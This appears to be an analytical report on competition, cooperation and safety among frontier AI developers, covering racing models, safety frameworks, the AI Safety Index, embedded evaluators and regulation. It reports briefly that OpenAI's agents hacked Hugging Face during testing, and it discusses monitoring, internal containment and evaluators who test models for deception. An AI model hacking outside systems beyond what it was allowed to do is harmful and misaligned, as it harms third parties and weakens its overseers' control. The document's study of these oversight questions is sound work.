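| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

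In every row of the table, five teams are more dangerous than two, and less hostile teams are safer. Teams are also safer when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks.

More teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own strength. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.3 percent, because the winner of a larger race is likely to be strong and therefore careful. If capabilities are public, the same change raises the chance from 10 to 22 percent. AI developers can compare one another's released models on public rankings, so the public case is probably closer to reality, though they know less about rivals' unreleased models.

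The model has a single finish line, no regulator and no chance to correct a mistake, so its percentages are not forecasts. But its rule about the leader's margin seems plausible in any race where being first is worth a lot.

### How unsafe development spreads by imitation

The teams in that model work out their best choice in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that developers copy others that are doing better. In its model, pairs of developers from a population of 100 race through W rounds of work. Acting safely reduces a developer's payoff by c in each round, while an unsafe developer avoids this loss and works s times as fast.

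In each round the pair divides a market worth b in proportion to speed, and the first to finish the last round wins a prize B. Developers that tie share it. An unsafe developer has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In each round it also has a probability f of being caught working unsafely and losing that round's income. The values below use W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, f = 0.5 and p = 0.6.

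| Developer and opponent | Average payoff per round | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Safe against unsafe | (1 − f)b/(s + 1) + fb − c | 2 |
| Unsafe against safe | (1 − p) × [sB/W + (1 − f)sb/(s + 1)] | 60 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | (1 − p) × [sB/2W + (1 − f²)b/2] | 31 |

Two safe developers earn 51 each and two unsafe ones earn 31 each, so all developers would be better off in a safe industry. But an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one against either kind of opponent.

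A developer copies another's approach with a probability that depends on the difference in their payoffs. At the imitation strength Han and colleagues used, the probability is 73 percent if the other earns 10 more and 95 percent if it earns 30 more. One unsafe developer among 99 safe ones earns about 10 more than the rest, so its approach tends to spread until everyone earns 31.

When the prize is much larger than the income along the way, safe development is better for all the developers if p is above 1 − 1/s, but it spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer that avoids a setback wins three times as much as a safe one over two races, one against each kind of opponent. The unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes in total, and the safe one wins half a prize.

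With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, all the developers gain by taking risks. Above 78 percent, the danger of a setback makes them careful. In between, unsafe development spreads even though it leaves every developer worse off.

Han and colleagues found that this middle range grows when more developers compete in each race, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that takes the prize. Extending their calculation raises the upper threshold to 88 percent for three developers and 94 percent for five.

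If the prize is far off, ordinary income matters more, and developers do well if they are always safe or if they start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Han and colleagues even found cases where more risk-taking would benefit the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI already have large revenues, which might suggest a long race. But managers who think AI capable of improving itself is a year away will behave as if the race is short, even if they are wrong.

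The model also includes only the developers' own payoffs. If they bore a tenth of the harm from a setback, they would weigh a 60 percent risk like a 6 percent risk. They would all cut corners and gain by it, while outsiders suffered most of the damage.

### Barnett's Red Queen

Both models treat competition as a source of danger and take the competitors' abilities as given. William Barnett, an organizational ecologist at Stanford, argued that competition also improves those abilities. A company under pressure looks for ways to improve. If it finds one, it becomes a stronger rival, so its competitors have to improve too. Barnett named this process after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must keep running just to stay in the same place.

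A company's rank may not change during this process, but all the companies become more capable. A company protected from competition by its size or by regulation doesn't face the same pressure to improve. It may survive for decades because it has no strong challengers, while performing worse than companies that had to compete.

Barnett and Morten Hansen tested the idea in 1996 on retail banks in Illinois from 1900 to 1993. State law prevented banks from opening branches for much of this period, so most of a bank's rivals were nearby. Banks that had recently faced more competition were less likely to fail, while those whose competition lay in the distant past were more likely to fail, perhaps because they were still applying outdated lessons.

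In a 2005 study of iron ore mines, James Schmitz measured performance more directly. Mines around the Great Lakes had faced no foreign competition in their home market for nearly a century. Then, in the early 1980s, Brazilian producers began offering cheaper ore in Chicago. The local mines' output per hour of work had changed little in the previous decade, but it doubled within a few years, mostly because the mines changed working practices they had survived with for decades.

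Competition of this kind may do little to reduce the risk of rare disasters, since customers can't judge that risk. A developer without rivals would probably make slower progress, which would give safety researchers more time, but it might also become careless about security and testing.

### Ten developers, three or one

The table shows what these arguments imply for different numbers of developers. The first row uses the public-capability case with μ = 1 and e = 1, the second extends the imitation model with s = 1.5, and the third gives each developer an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a flaw that affects all of them.

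| | Ten developers | Three developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of disaster (Armstrong and colleagues) | 91% | 75% | 0% |
| Setback risk needed for safe development to win out (Han and colleagues) | 98% | 88% | 33% |
| Chance that at least one developer notices a shared flaw | 97% | 66% | 30% |
| Pressure to improve (Barnett) | Strong | Strong if they are closely matched | Weak |

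The zero for a single developer follows from the model's assumption that a team cuts safety only to beat someone else. But investors waiting for returns or a government in a hurry could also push a lone developer to cut safety. In the imitation model, a lone developer would still choose speed if its own risk of a setback were below 33 percent.

The bigger problem with having only one developer is that it has no rival to expose its mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found, including faults. A single developer could hire outside evaluators, but they would have no other company's models to compare with its own, so a regulator could hardly tell whether a fault was unavoidable or due to carelessness.

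Two close rivals may also race harder than ten distant ones. With capabilities public and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 95 percent for two teams separated by 0.05 in capability and 50 percent for ten teams whose leader is 0.5 ahead. Adding teams increases the average danger only because it tends to bring the top two closer together. Anthropic and OpenAI are very close competitors, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come later without their rivalry.

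On the other hand, a few rivals can reach an agreement more easily than many can. Two developers have one relationship to manage, three have three, and ten have 45. A broken promise is also easier to notice among three companies than among ten. So an industry with two or three close rivals may be the most dangerous kind if they can't cooperate and one of the safer kinds if they can.

### Amodei's essay and the safety talks

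The leading developers tried to cooperate in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

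Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

The order fits the racing models, because a company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals are slowing down too. Armstrong and colleagues also suggested that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous choices they would make on their own. But their warning about knowledge still applies. If evaluators told each developer how close its rivals were, the race could get worse. Evaluators would need to report on safety without revealing much about capability.

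Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other laboratories, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The three companies later planned a joint standards body, to open by early 2027, but disagreed about whether it should test models itself.

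President Trump, who had just called fears of AI a hoax, preferred voluntary promises. At the end of September, he and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord like that may improve oversight inside each company, but it doesn't change the incentive to race.

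### The antitrust objection

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint slowdown looks a lot like such an agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some legal experts think a coordinated pause could count as restricting output. Amodei wanted the government to mediate or to grant a narrow waiver. Lehane saw no need for a waiver and pointed out that airlines already share safety information.

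Amodei and Lehane may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can share safety information without hurting customers, as when two airlines tell each other about a faulty part. Developers could also agree to release better models more slowly. Only that kind of agreement would directly slow the race, but it is much harder to defend in court because customers would have to wait for the better models.

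Legal uncertainty can discourage both kinds. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may stop developers from testing models together or sharing information, even where this would clearly help. An article in Lawfare proposed that antitrust agencies promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, instead of treating such research as automatically illegal. A bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let developers share information about certain dangers, including biological threats and loss of control over AI.

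On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements and did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. The plaintiffs treated Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. They also cited Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk. If courts accept this reasoning, developers will have a reason to avoid asking in public whether cooperation is legal.

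### Whether cooperation shields incumbents

Critics suspect that the leaders want protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said the companies were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to Yildirim. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Gomez has an interest too, since stricter rules might raise Cohere's costs. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for a slowdown.

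Amodei had already answered part of this criticism in an August post, which The Code/X Archive preserves. He wrote that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. A California law that Anthropic backed exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would limit the best models but let developers that are catching up continue.

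If a government adopted that design, it would do little to protect Anthropic from Cohere or Mistral, but it could protect it from OpenAI and Google, because a limit on the best models would make it harder for them to overtake Anthropic. Other motives are possible. In August, before the essay appeared, Siegler (2026) suggested in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading developers might be holding models back to control their spending, or because they had run out of computing power. They might also have been worried about what their models were doing, and the July hacks gave them good reason to be.

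In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead. Slowing the leaders so that smaller developers can catch up would therefore leave the leaders less room for caution once the limits ended or a competitor ignored them. An agreement among American companies would not cover Moonshot or other Chinese developers, which are already close behind.

Amodei (2026) believes that competition can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. It reports that other companies then became more interested in those practices. Amodei admits that this works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The mechanism is plausible because developers compete hard for researchers, but the evidence is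 one employer's account of its own influence. The effect would also weaken in an industry with a single developer, which could not lose researchers to a competitor.

### Altman's remark about a merger

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) dates the report to 19 October and attributes it to two people who knew what was said at the meeting. Some October headlines based on the report suggested that Altman wanted the leading developers to merge, though OpenAI had not published a plan.

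龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* gives the fullest account of what Altman said. Of three options, Altman leaned towards an international agency that would enforce safety standards, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The second was a merger, which he named after Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, who had proposed a joint international laboratory about ten years earlier. In the third, one company would use its economic power to deprive all the others of computing power, which Altman called obviously bad. The report is therefore evidence that OpenAI's chief executive had discussed a merger, but not that he supported one.

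Altman also said that the first two options needed large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI could not give ground to competitors in the meantime. Only weeks earlier, he had told staff that OpenAI might slow down. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI would slow down only alongside others, which is how developers in both racing models get stuck racing.

According to 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), OpenAI's board approached Amodei in November 2023 about replacing Altman and merging with Anthropic, and Amodei declined both. The companies are now worth far more and compete more fiercely, so a voluntary merger seems even less likely.

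The effect of a merger would depend on which developers took part. Suppose three developers have publicly known capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and e = 1. The leader's margin is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the first and second merged and kept a capability of 0.9, the margin would grow to 0.4 and the chance would fall to 60 percent. If the second and third merged and reached 0.8, the margin would shrink to 0.1 and the chance would rise to 90 percent, even though this merger would also leave two developers.

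## Are safety practices becoming more alike, and are they improving?

The leading developers' published safety rules have grown more alike since 2023, partly because four of them have weakened the same promise. Their practices are harder to observe. Outside experts found a wider gap between the best and worst companies in July 2026 than seven months earlier, so practices may not have become as similar as the published rules. The clearest recent improvement is that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

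### Pressure, imitation and shared training

Hannan and Freeman asked in 1977 why there are so many kinds of organizations. In 1983, DiMaggio and Powell asked why organizations in the same field are so similar. Their article, *The iron cage revisited* (reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), argues that managers who try to change their organizations for sensible reasons often end up making them more alike. They called this process isomorphism and traced it to three sources.

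DiMaggio and Powell describe three processes that make organizations more alike. The first is pressure from governments and from other organizations that a company depends on. The second is imitation, in which managers who don't know what works copy an organization that seems successful. The third is shared professional training, because people who studied the same subjects and move between the same employers bring the same idea of good practice. DiMaggio and Powell expected more resemblance where organizations depend on the same few sources of support, have vague goals and use technology that people understand poorly. AI developers fit this description well. All three processes can spread a practice without evidence that it works.

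Safety frameworks probably spread by imitation at first. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required them, although governments had begun asking for safety policies. Pressure became more important after the Seoul summit, which set a February 2025 deadline for publishing them. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere published frameworks in the first half of that month.

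The companies' safety frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements, and keeps its original framework for its own approach. The two may define catastrophic risk differently. Legal pressure can therefore make companies' legal documents more alike while their own rules continue to differ.

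It is harder to tell when shared training began to have an effect. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea of such safety frameworks in 2023. People who had worked together might have written similar rules even without copying a competitor.

### Imitation and exit

Practices can also become uniform because the companies that did things differently have closed. Suppose three developers hire outside experts to attack their models before release, and three others rely on automated tests. Someone who looked only at the surviving developers would find that they all use outside experts, whether the second group had copied the first or closed.

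After imitation, however, six teams are looking for dangers, and some of their staff still know how to run the automated tests. After the exits, only three teams are left, and the knowledge of automated testing may be gone. A government that wants to preserve variety could respond to imitation by encouraging developers to try different methods, but to respond to exits it would need to keep developers in business or help new ones start.

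Developers' exits explain very little of the similarity among AI safety frameworks so far. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with frameworks. Of the six developers founded between 2021 and 2023 that had exited by February 2026, only xAI is on the list, and its framework stayed in place after it stopped being independent. The industry lost no listed framework when the other five exited, though they may have had useful methods that they never published.

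In 1985, the organization theorist Graham Astley argued that population ecology explains how organizations within an established industry become uniform and stable, but not where new kinds of organization come from. He proposed that researchers study whole communities of different populations, because new forms often arise outside existing populations.

Astley's criticism applies well to AI safety. METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and the UK AI Security Institute all began work in 2022 or later, and none is a developer. They have introduced ways of testing models that a study of developers alone would miss. Consolidation among developers might therefore reduce the variety of safety practice less than you would expect from the number of exits, provided the evaluators don't come to depend on the surviving developers for money and access.

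### What the frameworks contain

The table compares three frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned AI |
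| Thresholds | Four, mostly in words | "High" and "Critical" for each danger | "Critical capability levels" |
| When a model crosses one | Planned safeguards, plus delay if Anthropic has a clear lead | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards and a safety case before wide release |
| Outside review | Compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or for the most capable models if the public report leaves out important details | At OpenAI's discretion | Where "required or appropriate" |
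| Who approves | Chief executive and a senior safety officer, sometimes also the board and the trust | Company leaders, with advice from an internal group | An internal governance body |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all name dangers, describe how capable a model would have to be to make each one serious, and link that level to safeguards. They disagree about which dangers to include. OpenAI stopped treating manipulation as one of its main dangers in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added it five months later. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about hacking, although Anthropic has restricted access to some models because they were so good at hacking.

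Most thresholds are too vague for an outsider to check. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more precise than most. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. But Anthropic must also judge whether automation plausibly caused the doubling, so people who agree on the figures could still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

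OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards. The Critical level therefore allows development and release under certain conditions, and OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

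The three companies also leave the final decision to insiders. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case (a written argument that the model is safe enough) before any wide release. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the latest revision for raising a security standard but describes the new governance section as thin. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety group. Anthropic's policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

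### The retreat from promises to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

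Anthropic still makes a narrower promise. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The leader in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled behaves in much the same way. OpenAI is close behind and Moonshot is only months behind, so Anthropic would rarely have to delay under this promise.

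OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Its April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). One of the index's graders thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But OpenAI made its change ten months before Anthropic did, so Anthropic cannot have started the trend. The four companies may have copied one another or reacted separately to the same competitors.

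A conditional promise can still be useful. If two developers each promise to pause if the other does, both keep their word whether they both pause or both carry on. Which happens depends on whether either will go first and whether each can check on the other. In 2026 several leading companies said they could support a joint pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that none had committed to moving first or defined what would trigger a pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a lasting alternative.

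Anthropic added other duties when it gave up the broader promise. It must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and show the full version to at least 200 employees. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. In Hannan and Freeman's terms, Anthropic has made itself more accountable, because outsiders can learn more about why it took a risk, though it has promised less about which risks it will refuse.

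### Shared wording and shared practice

A company can change its safety practices without changing its published framework. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Comparing published frameworks would not have shown which account was right.

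OpenAI's practice has also moved ahead of its framework. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, it tightened its monitoring. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, they stop the process that triggered it (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI said that its framework, written largely in 2023, was out of date for models that could hack on their own, and that it was preparing a new version.

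The companies seem to be converging on one useful practice, paying more attention to models before release. Anthropic's risk reports must cover some models that only its own staff use, including any that do large-scale research unsupervised. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, begins with how the company contains models during research. OpenAI's July hacks happened during testing, so these rules address a danger that has already caused harm. It will take longer to find out how well the companies follow them.

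Developers also omit some of the same safety practices. The experts who graded the companies for the July index found that none had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models under review. In such a trial, researchers compare volunteers who use an AI model with volunteers who don't, on a task related to a dangerous one, such as making a weapon. Almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests. At OpenAI, outside testers finished their work only after many employees had been using the model for some time.

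### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its July 2026 index. The experts considered 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Each expert graded the areas they knew and chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

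| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
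| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received a lower grade than before, three received the same grade and one received a higher grade. The top grade stayed at C+ while the bottom grade fell from D- to F, so the gap widened, when it should have narrowed if safety practices were becoming more alike.

Some of the changes are too small to matter. OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, and one passage in the institute's report still gives the company a C+. The July edition also added an expert and two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use. These additions could have lowered a company's grade even if its practices hadn't changed. xAI's fall is harder to dismiss, since it dropped from fourth place to seventh and the graders found no evidence of a meaningful safety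 team.

Over a longer period, the leaders improved and then stopped improving.

| Edition | Companies graded | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | C | D+ | D+ | F | D- |
| July 2025 | 7 | C+ | C | C- | D | D |
| December 2025 | 8 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

*Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), the institute's announcement of the July 2025 edition, described incremental progress alongside dangerous gaps. The experts grade companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, so in principle every company's grade could rise at once. But the standards leave a lot to judgement, and the experts may have come to expect more as models became more capable. A company that took the same precautions in 2026 as in 2024 might deserve a lower grade,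 because those precautions would protect people less well.

The grades rest mainly on public documents, and companies choose what to publish. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek, for example, could test its models carefully in private and still get a failing grade. The institute also has little information on how much developers spend to protect their models from theft, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

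Leaving out the grades for information sharing barely changes the ranking. Based on the published letter grades, Anthropic's average falls from 2.55 to 2.40, and only Alibaba and Z.ai change places, having been 0.01 apart. The remaining grades still depend partly on what companies disclose, because the experts also needed published evidence to grade testing, governance and safety frameworks.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the July hacks, OpenAI's pause in August or its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Some of these events would probably have lowered OpenAI's grade, and others might have raised it.

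### Counting elements and scoring criteria

METR used a method that leaves less to judgement. It recorded which elements the twelve frameworks had in common, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which nine of them contain. But this method counts a vague threshold the same as a precise one, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions METR covered. The comparison is good evidence that the frameworks shared an outline by the end of 2025, but little evidence of how well they would work.

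In late 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, tried to measure quality in more detail by scoring the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from industries with serious safety risks. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52 percent.

The 17-point difference is a reason to want some variety. If every company had copied the highest-scoring framework, the better ideas in the others would have disappeared. Companies would gain more by copying individual practices from one another, but they would have to know which practices work. SaferAI's results are not fully independent of the July index, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, though the institute's experts did their own grading.

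### What different tests are worth

Suppose three developers' models all have the same hidden danger, and each developer uses a test that misses it 20 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss the danger is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 48.8 percent. If they all use the same test, they either all find the danger or all miss it, so both chances are 20 percent.

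| | All miss the danger | At least one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers with independent tests | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Two developers with independent tests | 4% | 36% |
| One developer, or any number with one common test | 20% | 20% |

The first column applies if developers share what they find before release, because one successful test is then enough to warn everyone. Independent tests are 25 times less likely than identical ones to leave the danger undiscovered. The second column applies if developers keep their findings to themselves and one bad release is enough to cause a disaster. Independent tests then more than double the risk, because any of the three developers might have the test that fails.

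For this purpose, three developers with the same test are equivalent to one. Imitation can therefore remove as much variety in testing as a merger would, without reducing the number of companies. In practice, developers' tests are neither identical nor fully independent. If they shared a blind spot half the time and were independent otherwise, all three would miss the danger 10.4 percent of the time, and at least one would miss it 34.4 percent of the time.

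A common test might also be better than the tests it replaced, because developers could pool their money and experts. If developers did not share findings, a common test that missed 10 percent of dangers would be much safer than three independent tests that each missed 20 percent. If they did share findings, the common test would have to miss less than 0.8 percent to do better. But sharing would also expose each developer to more false alarms. If each independent test raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, at least one of the three will do so about 14 percent of the time, and developers that often receive false warnings may start to ignore warnings.

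The example assumes that all the models share the same danger. That is plausible if the danger comes from a weakness in a training method that everyone uses, but less so if it comes from one company's data, in which case a warning would do little for other developers.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

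OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Like other outside evaluators, they cannot stop a release.

Embedded evaluators can observe what outside graders have to infer from documents. For instance, they could check whether staff stop a suspicious process within 30 minutes. The arrangements also go further than the frameworks did. Anthropic's July policy required an outside review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one, or if the report covered a model above the threshold for automated research and left important information out of the public version.

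METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to compare them. It presumably can't pass one company's secrets to the other, but its staff can learn from a fault at Anthropic what to look for at OpenAI. The two competitors would then get some of the benefit of sharing findings without exchanging anything directly. Sharing an evaluator also carries some risk, because if METR's methods missed a danger at one company, they would probably miss it at the other too. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, might find that danger using different methods.

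## How do regulation, liability and merger control affect who survives?

Law is part of the environment that selects among AI developers. It can make careless developers lose money, which competition alone seldom does, but it also creates costs that large developers bear more easily than small ones. The rules for frontier developers in late 2026 are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on survival, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

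### Fixed costs

A developer needs lawyers, testers and written reports even if it has few customers. The table assumes an invented compliance cost of €10 million a year. The last column uses the real maximum fine for model developers under the EU's AI Act, which is 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Maximum EU fine as a share of revenue |
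|---|---|---|
| €50 million | 20% | 30% |
| €500 million | 2% | 3% |
| €5 billion | 0.2% | 3% |
| €50 billion | 0.02% | 3% |

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows that compliance costs can change an industry's make-up. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google Play left after the law took effect, and that the rate of new apps fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones, so concentration among suppliers temporarily rose by 17 percent.

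Most apps, however, are tiny businesses. Thinking Machines Lab had little revenue when it raised $2 billion, and €10 million would have been about half a percent of that. Compliance costs alone probably won't put a developer out of business if it can afford frontier training. They are more dangerous to companies that train smaller models, and some of those companies might otherwise have grown into frontier developers.

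### Size and compute thresholds

Legislators can spare small companies by applying the heavier duties only above a certain size. They have measured size by the developer's revenue and by the number of arithmetic operations it used to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations for the heavier duties | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
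| Revenue threshold | None | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | Above $500 million |
| Open-weight models | Lighter paperwork, but only below 10²⁵ | No exemption | No exemption |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of sales or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Under the EU law, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also test it for large-scale dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a model trained with fewer operations if it considers the model equally dangerous.

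In California, a developer above both thresholds must publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer with a large model but less revenue is exempt from this requirement, but must still publish a shorter report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

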